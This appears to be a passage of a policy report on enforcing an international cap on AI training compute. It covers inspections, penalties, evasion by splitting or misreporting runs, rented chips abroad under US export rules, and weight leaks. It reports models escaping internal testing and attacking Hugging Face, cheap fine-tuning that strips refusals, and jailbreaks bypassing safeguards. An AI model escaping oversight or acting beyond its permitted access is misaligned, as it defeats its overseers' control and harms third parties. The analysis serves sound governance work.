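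Companies will object that inspectors could leak their code and model weights. Bernabei and colleagues suggest that inspectors collect only what they need for the declared purpose, such as checking whether a run passed a threshold, and leave the training data alone. In the United States, inspectors would usually need a warrant if the owner did not consent, since the Supreme Court required one for workplace safety inspections in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). Obstructing inspectors would itself raise suspicion, and Baker and colleagues propose that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in its own right.

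Penalties must be large to deter companies when this much money is at stake. Suppose a company expects to gain $2 billion from an illegal model and thinks it has a one in four chance of getting caught. If it keeps the model either way, only a fine above $8 billion would make the violation unprofitable on average. If the state confiscates the model before the company profits from it, the figure falls to $6 billion. Few start-ups could pay either sum, so the law also needs penalties for individuals, such as prison for executives who knowingly sign a false declaration. Penalties cannot undo a finished training run, so officials also need the power to stop one midway. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) includes a recommendation for a similar power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency.

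### Ways under the threshold

A company that wants to train a forbidden model can try to split the work among sites too small to be monitored. Chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, so companies normally put them in one place with very fast connections. But several sites can each train a copy of the model and merge their changes only occasionally, with some loss of efficiency. MIRI warns that monitoring only the large data centres gives cheats a reason to split training this way. Thirty sites with 975 chips each would supply the 29,000 that the run needs, and none would appear in a register that lists only sites with at least 1,000 chips.

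Splitting the work between legal entities is an even cheaper way to evade the cap. One company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and sells the weights to an affiliate, which trains it with another 6 × 10^25. Each company stays under the cap, but the model has been trained with a total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The remedy is to count operations by model, including those used to train any earlier model whose weights it inherited, and to treat companies under common ownership as one.

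Setting up shell companies to divide a training run is deliberate, but a company can also undercount a divided run by accident. It may use two sites because neither has enough electricity, or build a new release on last year's model, and its staff may never add together the computing used in each part.

Developers can also stay under the limit by classifying training as inference, which means running a finished model to get answers from it. Most chips that do inference can also train. If a company labels a secret training run "customer service", an inspector might catch the lie because large-scale training has distinctive patterns of power use and network traffic. The boundary is less clear in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts many tasks and developers adjust it towards the attempts that succeed. Producing the attempts is inference, and Dean and Larsen classify it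 as internal inference. An engineer could therefore count only the adjustments in good faith and leave out much of the computing. The limit's text should say that inference counts as training whenever its output is used to train a model.

Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining, the main run in which a model learns to predict text. A cap on pretraining alone would miss a good deal of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, his counterpart at Anthropic, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning at all.

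Figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of Kaplan's article, show how much later training matters. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A cap on pretraining compute would create the same incentive. If the rule leaves out later training, a company can use this route without bad intentions or carelessness. If the rule includes it, a company can still break the cap by negligently leaving the later stages out of its total.

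#### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a strong model, collects the answers (ideally with the reasoning behind them) and trains a weaker model to reproduce them. This can take very little computation. Training takes about six operations per parameter (a number in the model's weights) for every token (a word or piece of a word). Training an existing model of 100 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of the stronger model's answers therefore takes about 6 × 10^21 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the cap. Two H100s could perform that many operations in 100 days.

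Those operations would not appear in any plausible register or meter. The best place to intervene is the company that runs the stronger model, which can limit how much each customer extracts, close suspicious accounts and hide the model's reasoning. Hiding the reasoning is not fully reliable, however. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that researchers at Xint found a flaw in an OpenAI process that let them move reasoning traces between models, which could make it cheaper to distil a rival.

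Distillation mostly spreads capability that somebody has already built, so if no model above the cap existed, a distiller would have nothing forbidden to copy. The danger comes from models above the cap that were trained before the agreement, or by a developer with special permission, and that customers can still use. Some distillation is clearly deliberate, such as harvesting a model's answers through thousands of fake accounts. But the web is full of text written by AI, and a developer who gathers training data from it will absorb some of a stronger model's output unintentionally. A rule that added the stronger model's entire training compute to the total of anyone who learned from it would therefore put much of the industry in breach.

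#### Wrong numbers

Plain misreporting needs no technical skill, because the company just trains the model and reports less computation than it used. Utilisation is the easiest figure to falsify, since outsiders can count chips and days but can't easily see how hard the chips worked. Over 100 days, 29,000 H100s deliver about 7.5 × 10^25 operations at 30% utilisation and 1.1 × 10^26 at 45%, so a company that ran them at 45% could make an unlawful training run look lawful by reporting 30%.

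Honest companies can also get this wrong. They may disagree about whether to count failed attempts, repeated calculations, or operations on shorter 8-bit numbers, which the H100 performs about twice as fast. A government could avoid most of these arguments by counting every chip-hour at the chip's full rated speed and capping the total. A cap of 2.5 × 10^26 rated operations is equivalent to 10^26 at 40% utilisation, and an inspector can verify it from a list of the chips and how long each was used. This penalises companies that use their chips inefficiently, but they can improve their efficiency.

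Sometimes a company's leaders won't know it has exceeded the limit. Dean and Larsen mention conspiracies hidden from management, and they expect that legal liability for the published figures would make chief executives and boards check them much more carefully. The practical answer is for the government to impose civil penalties for any overrun and reserve criminal charges for people who knew. The civil penalties should cover careless overruns because otherwise people who cheated deliberately would claim to have been careless.

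### How many chips the same model needs later

The number of chips needed to reach a given capability will fall over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach it with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. If that continues, a model that takes 29,000 H100s to train when the cap comes into force would take about 4,900 a year later and about 800 the year after.

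*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports slower progress. Patel and Han trained small models using the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025, and found that better data raised efficiency 12-fold over the period and better models raised it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or about 1.88-fold a year. The table shows both this rate and the faster one, for a 100-day training run at 2025 chip prices.

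| Years after the cap begins | Operations needed (sixfold rate) | H100s needed (sixfold rate) | Cost of those chips | H100s needed (1.88-fold rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | $900 million | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,900 | $150 million | 15,500 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 | $25 million | 8,300 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 140 | $4 million | 4,400 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 23 | $700,000 | 2,300 |

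The slower rate is probably too slow for this purpose. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the cap, and they left out reinforcement learning. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements do little in small runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. This is also a reason to distrust the bottom of the sixfold column, where the runs are small enough to lose some of those gains. The figure of 800 chips after two years is more plausible, since a run of 2.8 × 10^24 operations is still large.

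Under a fixed cap, more companies can build the model the cap was meant to prevent every year, and after the first year they can do so lawfully, because they no longer need 10^26 operations. Almost any well-funded start-up could raise $25 million. To keep the same capability off limits, governments would have to lower the threshold about sixfold each year, but that wouldn't reduce the number of companies able to build the model. By the third year, inspectors would be looking for clusters of 140 chips, which a great many ordinary businesses, hospitals and universities could own.

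Starting with a lower threshold gains some time. At the sixfold rate, a run at the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 would match today's 10^26 after about two and a half years. The MIRI draft also bans some AI research, and slower research would lengthen the times in every row of the table. Wherever the threshold starts, an agreement needs a way to lower it without negotiating a new treaty each time, and somebody has to measure efficiency well enough to decide how far to lower it. The developers who know the most about efficiency have the least reason to share that information.

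### What a cap of 10^26 would have allowed in 2026

The hypothetical cap already looks too high. Kaplan reported in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 operations, and many used considerably less. If a treaty with that cap had been in force since January, Anthropic could have trained most of its 2026 models without changing anything.

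*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, and noted that the total includes reinforcement learning, so stricter counting would not make the cap work. One such proposal, Plan A, would publish advances in training methods, assuming that inspectors were monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If much smaller clusters are enough, publishing the methods would help the projects that nobody is monitoring.

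Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought the damage was smaller. Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models, but the strongest may well have used more computation. Nesov supposed that Claude Fable 5.0, from the company's most capable line, took 3 × 10^26 operations. If training has since become three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 operations to match it. If those guesses are right, the cap would have stopped the top model in 2026, but another year of improvement would bring it well inside the limit.

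Nesov, a careful outsider working from public information, also halved his own estimate of the computing used to train Anthropic's Opus 4 models after Kaplan's article, from about 50,000 H100s' worth to about 25,000. With errors that large, a government can't tell from outside whether a company used 0.8 or 1.6 times the permitted amount, and it will need the company's logs.

### Can a breach hide if frontier training needs huge sites?

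Defenders of compute caps can answer that the best models still come from very large data centres, which are expensive, use enormous amounts of power and are hard to hide. MIRI makes the same factual claim, and it holds for whichever models are newest. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big pretraining run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. On the assumptions used here, that is about 440,000 H100s running for 100 days. If each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the site draws some 600 megawatts, roughly the output of a mid-sized power station, and no company is going to use that much power in secret.

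However, a company can still hide a training run in a visible building. The 29,000 chips needed to break the 10^26 cap would be under 7% of the chips at that site, about the margin of error that Dean and Larsen hope auditors can achieve. The register is therefore very little help with the largest companies, and enforcement depends on logs, inspections and staff who are willing to talk.

The argument also covers only the newest models. If the purpose of a limit is to stop anyone getting ahead of today's frontier, watching the giant sites may be enough for some time. But if some fixed level of capability is dangerous in itself, companies that reach it two years later matter just as much. Their 800 chips, at 1.4 kilowatts each, would draw about 1.1 megawatts, an ordinary load for a commercial data centre. They also fall below the scale Baker and colleagues designed their methods for, which is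 thousands of chips running for months. If a register starts at 1,000 chips, developers could match today's 10^26 model without appearing on it after slightly less than two years at the sixfold rate, or a little more than five at the slower one.

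## Reaching firms that train on rented computers abroad

In the invented case, the company trained its model on chips that a subsidiary rented in a third country, where the home government's inspectors had no authority. Three states had some power over that training run, but each would have seen only part of the arrangement. The company's home state could give orders to the parent company, the host state could send police into the building, and the state whose export laws covered the chips could have blocked their export there.

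### The home state, the host state and the chip supplier

A company normally has the nationality of the country where it is registered. That country, the home state, can forbid the parent company from training above the cap anywhere in the world, order it to make its subsidiaries comply, and prosecute its directors. It can also demand the parent's contracts and accounts. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million hours of H100 time. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that costs $140 million, enough that an auditor should notice it in the accounts.

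The subsidiary is harder to reach because it is legally a company of the country where it is registered, and it may pay the rent from money it earned there. The home state can punish the parent for what the subsidiary does, as the United States has done in its Iran sanctions since 2012. Under those sanctions, foreign companies that an American company owns or controls must follow most of the same rules as their owner, and the owner pays the fine if they don't. This doesn't work if the founders leave and start an independent company overseas. Even if the parent cooperates, the home state can't force the data centre's operator to hand over logs.

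The host state has the most physical control. It can attach conditions to a data centre's permit, inspect the building, cut off the electricity and seize the chips. It can see how much electricity the site uses and what machines came through customs, and it can require the operator to name its customers. But a customer's name may reveal little about who owns the customer or what the chips are computing. The engineers are also in another country, out of the host state's reach, and once they have copied the finished weights home, seizing the chips won't recover the weights.

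The supplier state's power comes from export law. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips in the United States and has them made in Taiwan, but US law claims authority over many foreign-made products that depend on American technology or equipment. The United States can refuse a licence for a sale, attach conditions to it, or cut a customer off from later chips. It can see sales records and whatever buyers have to report, but not what a chip is doing after delivery. It also has little power over a data centre that already owns all the chips it needs or can buy them from someone else.

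### Objections to laws that reach abroad

Extraterritorial jurisdiction is a state's claim to govern conduct outside its territory. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice gave states wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad, but held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission.

Laws based on where a product or its technology came from cause much more argument than laws based on nationality, because they bind foreigners who may never have dealt with the state that made the laws. In 1982 President Reagan tried to obstruct a Soviet gas pipeline by forbidding foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and foreign companies using American technology under licence, to supply equipment for it. The European Community protested that this broke international law, and Britain and France ordered companies to deliver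 anyway. When Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of a Houston company, withheld seismic equipment a customer had ordered, a court in The Hague ruled that the company was Dutch and had to deliver. Reagan dropped the measures after about five months.

The European Union in 1996 and China in 2021 adopted blocking rules that let them forbid their own companies to obey certain foreign laws. A data centre operator could face a similar conflict if the supplier state told it to drop a tenant and the tenant's home state threatened to punish it for doing so.

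An agreed AI limit would remove much of this objection, because a host state that signs has consented to the rule. That state would still have to consent separately to foreign inspectors, and a state that never signed would have the same complaint the Europeans had in 1982.

### How companies could rent chips they could not buy

For years US export law treated owning a chip differently from using one over a network. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued an opinion that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its rules. It reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under that opinion, a foreign data centre could rent computing time to customers who would have needed a licence to receive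 the chips themselves.

Chinese companies have used rented chips. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how iFlyTek, a speech-recognition company on a US blacklist, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties.

In November 2023 the Bureau began requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, or to their foreign subsidiaries, wherever the chips were going. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the Bureau confirmed on 31 May 2026 that this requirement was still in force, although data centres that had received chips without the right licence could keep using them for the time being. A Chinese company therefore needed an American licence to install its own chips in Malaysia, but it could rent someone else's there. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export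 Control Landscape* called renting "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not import the chips.

The Bureau put some conditions on remote use. In May 2025 it warned that exporters might need a licence if they knew a cloud provider would train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons programmes. In January 2026 it issued a rule on licensed chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026), which required the recipient to check its customers so that blacklisted parties could not use the chips remotely.

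It was unclear how much further the Bureau could go without a new law. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 to give the Bureau power over remote access through cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy institute IAPS, supported the bill but warned that the Senate's version defined cloud infrastructure too narrowly. A US review of remote access began in August 2026, and companies rushed to reserve capacity in November.

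### The American rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it already binds companies, although the public can still comment until 19 January 2027. It is the fullest attempt yet to control training on rented chips, but it is one country's export control. It doesn't limit the size of anyone's model, and its main restriction applies only to customers from certain countries.

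The central provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations. A company needs a licence to export an advanced AI chip, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country, if it has "knowledge" that the chip will go to a data centre supplying significant computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", a list of countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The Bureau decides applications case by case.

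The licence applies to the chip, not the rental service, which probably eases the doubt about the Bureau's legal powers. But section 744.24 would not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents time in a data centre in Virginia, because the chips there have not been exported. The Remote Access Security Act would be a firmer basis for controlling such rentals.

#### Knowledge and changes of use

In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely, and officials can infer that awareness from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. An exporter therefore can't protect itself by not asking who is renting the computers. The rule also requires exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. This is close to the test for whether a government has tolerated a breach, but it applies to companies.

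Whether the rule applies to a sale depends on what the exporter knows at the time of the transaction, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A data centre could honestly buy chips to serve local banks, then take on a Chinese AI company as a customer a year later. The rule treats that later change of use as a transfer that needs its own licence, even if whoever then holds the chips had no part in the original sale. The rule still covers chips that have been put inside a foreign-made server.

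#### Linked sites and existing customers

Computing power counts as significant when it exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure US rules use for a chip's speed. A data centre's operator must add up the computing power it supplies to the restricted customers at one site or across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't stay below the threshold by putting 500 chips in each of ten connected buildings.

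It is less clear what happens when the customer links the clusters. A company could rent small clusters from several unrelated operators and use its own software to train one model across them. No operator would have networked its site with the others, and they might not know about each other.

Data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to restricted customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". Losing access to new chips is a serious threat to a company planning to expand, but would matter much less to one that wanted to finish a single training run on the chips it already had. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about the legality of past rentals contestable, so operators may dispute whether their earlier arrangements broke any rule.

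#### Five countries, two exemptions and a threat

The rule separately requires a licence for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will rent them. The Bureau considers chips sent there more likely than normal to be diverted to somebody they were not licensed for. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list.

Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this five-country requirement if suppliers file reports, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. They still need a licence if they serve the restricted customers above the threshold. The other exemption covers commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks videos on a social network. The Bureau does not regard these as the same security threat, but many of the chips that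 run them can also train language models. An operator relying on this exemption needs to keep checking what its tenant does after the contract begins.

The Bureau also warns that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". Possible consequences include import restrictions, tougher licensing, a lower status for the country in the US export system, and blacklisting of the companies involved. The rule's summary gives no test for distinguishing a government that tolerates evasion from one that tried to stop it and failed. A small host state with weak enforcement could therefore lose access to chips even if it had tried to stop the evasion.

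### What 12 million units can train

At about 15,800 units per chip, the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Dividing 12 million by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation over 100 days, that yields

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 operations.

The result is the same for newer chips rated by their 16-bit speed, because fewer of them are needed to reach the threshold of 12 million units (about 330 of Nvidia's B200s, for example). Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly double the number of operations.

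| Operations in 100 days | H100s needed | Total processing performance | Multiple of the US threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (the cap in MIRI's draft) | 290 | 4.6 million | 0.4 |
| 2.6 × 10^24 | 760 | 12 million | 1 |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 46 million | 4 |
| 10^26 (the invented cap) | 29,000 | 460 million | 39 |

A restricted customer that stays just under the threshold can adapt existing models, distil stronger ones and do a good deal of research. It could exceed MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 in less than six weeks. It would need more than ten years to reach the invented cap of 10^26, so the threshold is low enough today to catch a breach of that cap at a single site. But at the sixfold rate of improvement, in about two years a customer could train the equivalent of today's 10^26 model while staying under the threshold.

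The US threshold does not depend on how long the chips run, so a customer who rents 700 of them for five years stays below it but may break a training cap. Under an AI agreement, providers should therefore also report chip-hours. A customer who rented about 7 million H100-hours in total, on any number of chips, would have enough computing for a training run of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the invented cap.

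### When the chips themselves may have moved

Rented chips stay where the supplier expects them to be, whereas physical diversion means sending them to a different country or user, often with false paperwork. The best-known recent investigation concerns Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia.

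ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice departments, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents and Singapore police carried out checks at the company. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation.

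None of that is a finding that Megaspeed diverted chips. The joint statement of 16 November 2026 promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". Singapore's government confirmed its own investigation into possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia.

The case does show how long a capable government can take to act. More than two years after the investigation may have begun, Treasury Secretary Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a quarrel with China. If that is right, the supplier state could have acted but held back for diplomatic reasons. Commerce announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)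 that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the November rule. A foreign government trying to predict American enforcement would therefore have to work out which department's intentions to assess.

Diversion and rental also require different evidence. Inspectors can detect missing chips by comparing serial numbers in the building with the sales records. If the chips are all present but a tenant is using them to break the limits, the serial numbers will match, so inspectors need the operator's customer records.

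### Finding the customer behind the customer

Know-your-customer checks, which banks already use against money laundering, require a provider to find out who its customer is and who owns that customer. For a large computing contract, the provider would start with the company registration and trace its shareholders up to the ultimate parent company. It would also ask who will use the chips, because a customer can resell its computing time. After signing, it would compare what the customer said with its payments, log-in locations and chip-hours, and ask again if they didn't match.

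Intermediaries are the main difficulty. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the company Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. The data centre belongs to YTL, a Malaysian group. The report alone doesn't establish an offence, since Chinese companies had long been able to rent chips lawfully. But in such arrangements, a landlord that checks only its direct customer can miss the company using the chips. A good rule would forbid intermediaries from reselling access unless they disclose their customers, and would let landlords disconnect those that refuse.

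A provider can do little about a customer that splits its rentals among many providers. Thirty-nine unrelated providers could each rent 750 H100s to a different subsidiary of the same company, together roughly enough to break the 10^26 cap in 100 days. Each provider could check carefully and still see only a medium-sized customer. To detect the total, somebody has to collect all the providers' reports and add up the rentals by ultimate owner. If the providers are in several countries, their governments have to share the information.

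Suppliers sometimes impose rules of their own. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. This may discourage companies that exist mainly to serve Chinese customers, but it would be a poor way to limit training. A provider with 100,000 H100s could meet the revenue test while renting 49,000 of them to one Chinese company, if it rented the rest outside China at the same price. Those 49,000 chips could perform about 1.7 × 10^26 operations in 100 days.

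### What a treaty would require of each state

A treaty cap would apply to everyone, so governments would have to control companies that they now have reasons to help.

The United States would need new rules for American companies. Under the November rule, an American developer can rent any number of chips in Malaysia to train its own model, because section 744.24 concerns customers from the restricted countries and the five-country requirement exempts American ones. Congress would have to pass a law that applied the cap to American companies and the foreign companies they control. The law would also have to make developers report their overseas and domestic computing together, so that a training run split between Texas and Johor counted as one. Enforcement would be easier than in most countries because several of the largest cloud providers are American. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities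 with the right warrant or order can demand data that an American provider controls, even if the provider stores it abroad.

China would have to police rentals that now mainly concern the United States. It could require its companies to get permission for large foreign computing contracts, and its controls on foreign currency and overseas investment would help it trace the money. But Chinese companies that used intermediaries to hide a foreign cluster from the United States may have hidden it from their own government too. Declaring the cluster under a treaty could also give American prosecutors evidence of an export offence. China would have good reason to resist such declarations unless the parties agreed to use them only for checking compliance with the AI limit, or the United States licensed rentals that stayed within the limit.

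Malaysia would have to control the tenants of its data centres, whatever their nationality. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government knows of 117 approved data centre projects and plans to notify them once Washington officially communicates its requirements. The government also needs to know what happens inside the data centres. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that on 12 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the country was considering a law that would let it monitor data centres, including their use of advanced chips. To help enforce a treaty, such a law would need to make operators report large tenants and keep job logs, and let officials stop a run while they investigated it.

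Malaysia should then promptly tell the tenant's home state. If a Chinese subsidiary reserved 29,000 H100s in Johor, Malaysian officials could inspect the logs while Chinese officials questioned the parent company. Each government should have to act even if the other did nothing, because otherwise each could wait for the other to go first. The treaty would also need a rule for host states that haven't joined. Members could forbid their companies to rent large clusters there unless the operator accepted inspections, and supplier states could set the same condition for selling chips there.

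### Objections from host states and industry

Host states worry first about losing investment. Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion in data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the new US restrictions may endanger projects that depend on demand from Chinese AI companies. A government with that much investment at stake is strongly tempted not to look closely at its data centres' tenants. A treaty could reduce the temptation by applying the same limits in every competing host state, though Malaysia would still lose any business that depended on runs above the cap. Richer members could pay for Malaysia's inspectors, which would help with enforcement but wouldn't replace the lost investment.

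Malaysia is cooperating with the American restrictions. Johari told operators to comply with them, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that the government would review chip shipments with help from customs. But Malaysia had no vote on the American rule, which singles out companies from some countries, including China. It could more easily defend a law that its own parliament had passed and that treated American and Chinese tenants alike.

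Unclear duties are another common complaint. Johari asked Washington to explain its licensing requirements and how they apply to data centres that serve third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports a call for more guidance and support for companies. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia has told customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. If operators can't tell which customers are lawful, cautious ones may turn away harmless business. A treaty body could publish worked examples and answer operators' questions before they sign contracts. An operator that disclosed the facts and followed the answer should not face penalties if the customer lied.

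Cloud customers may also object to providers and governments examining their work. For most customers, the provider needs to report only their identity, ownership and chip-hours, without looking at code or data. A customer that rents enough chips for a run near the cap would have to accept closer inspection.

The strongest objection to one supplier state acting alone is that customers will go elsewhere. If the United States restricts rentals too tightly, Chinese companies have more reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers, and host states have more reason to install those chips. The United States would then lose sales and the records that come with them. A treaty that included both countries could cover Chinese chips too, but China would have to enforce it as a supplier. Any country that later learned to make good AI chips could reopen this gap if it stayed outside the treaty.

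## Preventing the leak or open release of model weights

A government that finds an unlawful training run in progress can cut off the electricity and seize the chips. After the run ends, it can still confiscate the model if nobody has copied it. Once someone has copied it, the government would have to find every copy, and each copy is only a file. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) likewise point out in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall a model after its developer deliberately publishes it.

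An illegal training run lasts for months, so inspectors can find it a few weeks late and still stop it. Nearly all the work of controlling model weights, however, has to be done before they leak.

### From one copy to many

GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is the clearest example of what each step after a leak requires, because anyone can already download it. It has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At eight bits each, they take up 320 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 43 minutes.

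Once model weights are leaked or released, other people put copies on their own servers and on file-sharing networks at almost no cost. A government can order a large website to remove the file, which discourages casual users. But a file-sharing network has no central server to shut down, and the order has no force in countries that ignore it.

The next step is to remove the safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests and ban users, but neither measure works on a copy that someone else is running. The only remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which further training can undo. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. If all of that were spent on renting H100s at $2 an hour, it would pay for roughly 9 × 10^20 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the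 cap in the invented case.

Many users won't have to remove a model's refusals themselves. In *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, jyn (2026) describes a copy of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, from which a group called DeAlignAI had removed the refusals. The copy was online about a week after the original. Clever prompting may also be enough. In simulated tests by Anthropic, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), simple techniques got past the full model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

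Running the full model takes powerful but standard hardware. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for the weights and some working space, and would rent for $16 an hour. jyn estimates that the Flash version needs $5,000 to $15,000 of hardware. Individual tasks are cheap too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the previous version, compared with about $85 for Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.6.

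A small group could therefore turn downloaded weights into a working model without safeguards for a few thousand dollars. This work would be too small to appear in a register of chip clusters or a log of large training runs.

### Theft, insider leaks and lawful publication

Weights can get out because an outsider steals them, someone permitted to hold them passes them on, or the developer publishes them. A government needs different measures against each.

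#### Theft by outsiders

As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a thief has good reason to keep quiet, and a company may not notice the theft or may not want to announce it. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system, apparently without reaching the models. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, who learned of it from the *New York Times* more than a year later.

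A thief may also have little to gain from publishing the weights. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia could not compete with OpenAI on price by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips. It would more likely want the model for its own hackers and researchers. A secret copy spreads less than a published one, but other governments may never learn that it exists.

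Security planners also have to think about attacks by AI systems. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, report that OpenAI models escaped internal testing in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Planners therefore have to count a developer's own models as possible intruders, along with criminals and foreign intelligence services.

#### Leaks by insiders and licensed recipients

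The best-known leak is that of LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta tried to share the weights carefully, giving them to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone on the forum 4chan posted a link to a copy. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the model kept circulating. Within two weeks of the leak, a programmer had run the smallest version on a laptop, and a Stanford team had turned it into a usable chatbot for less than $600.

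LLaMA was not dangerous by today's standards. Training the largest version took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of the hypothetical cap. That July, Meta itself published the next generation for almost anyone to use. The case matters because Meta lost control of the weights almost immediately, even though it had vetted the recipients and made them accept terms.

A smaller case shows how a developer can at least trace a leak. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a file. If a developer marks each recipient's copy differently, recipients know that a leak may lead back to them. The watermark does not help recover the model, and a skilled leaker may be able to remove it.

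#### Publication by the developer

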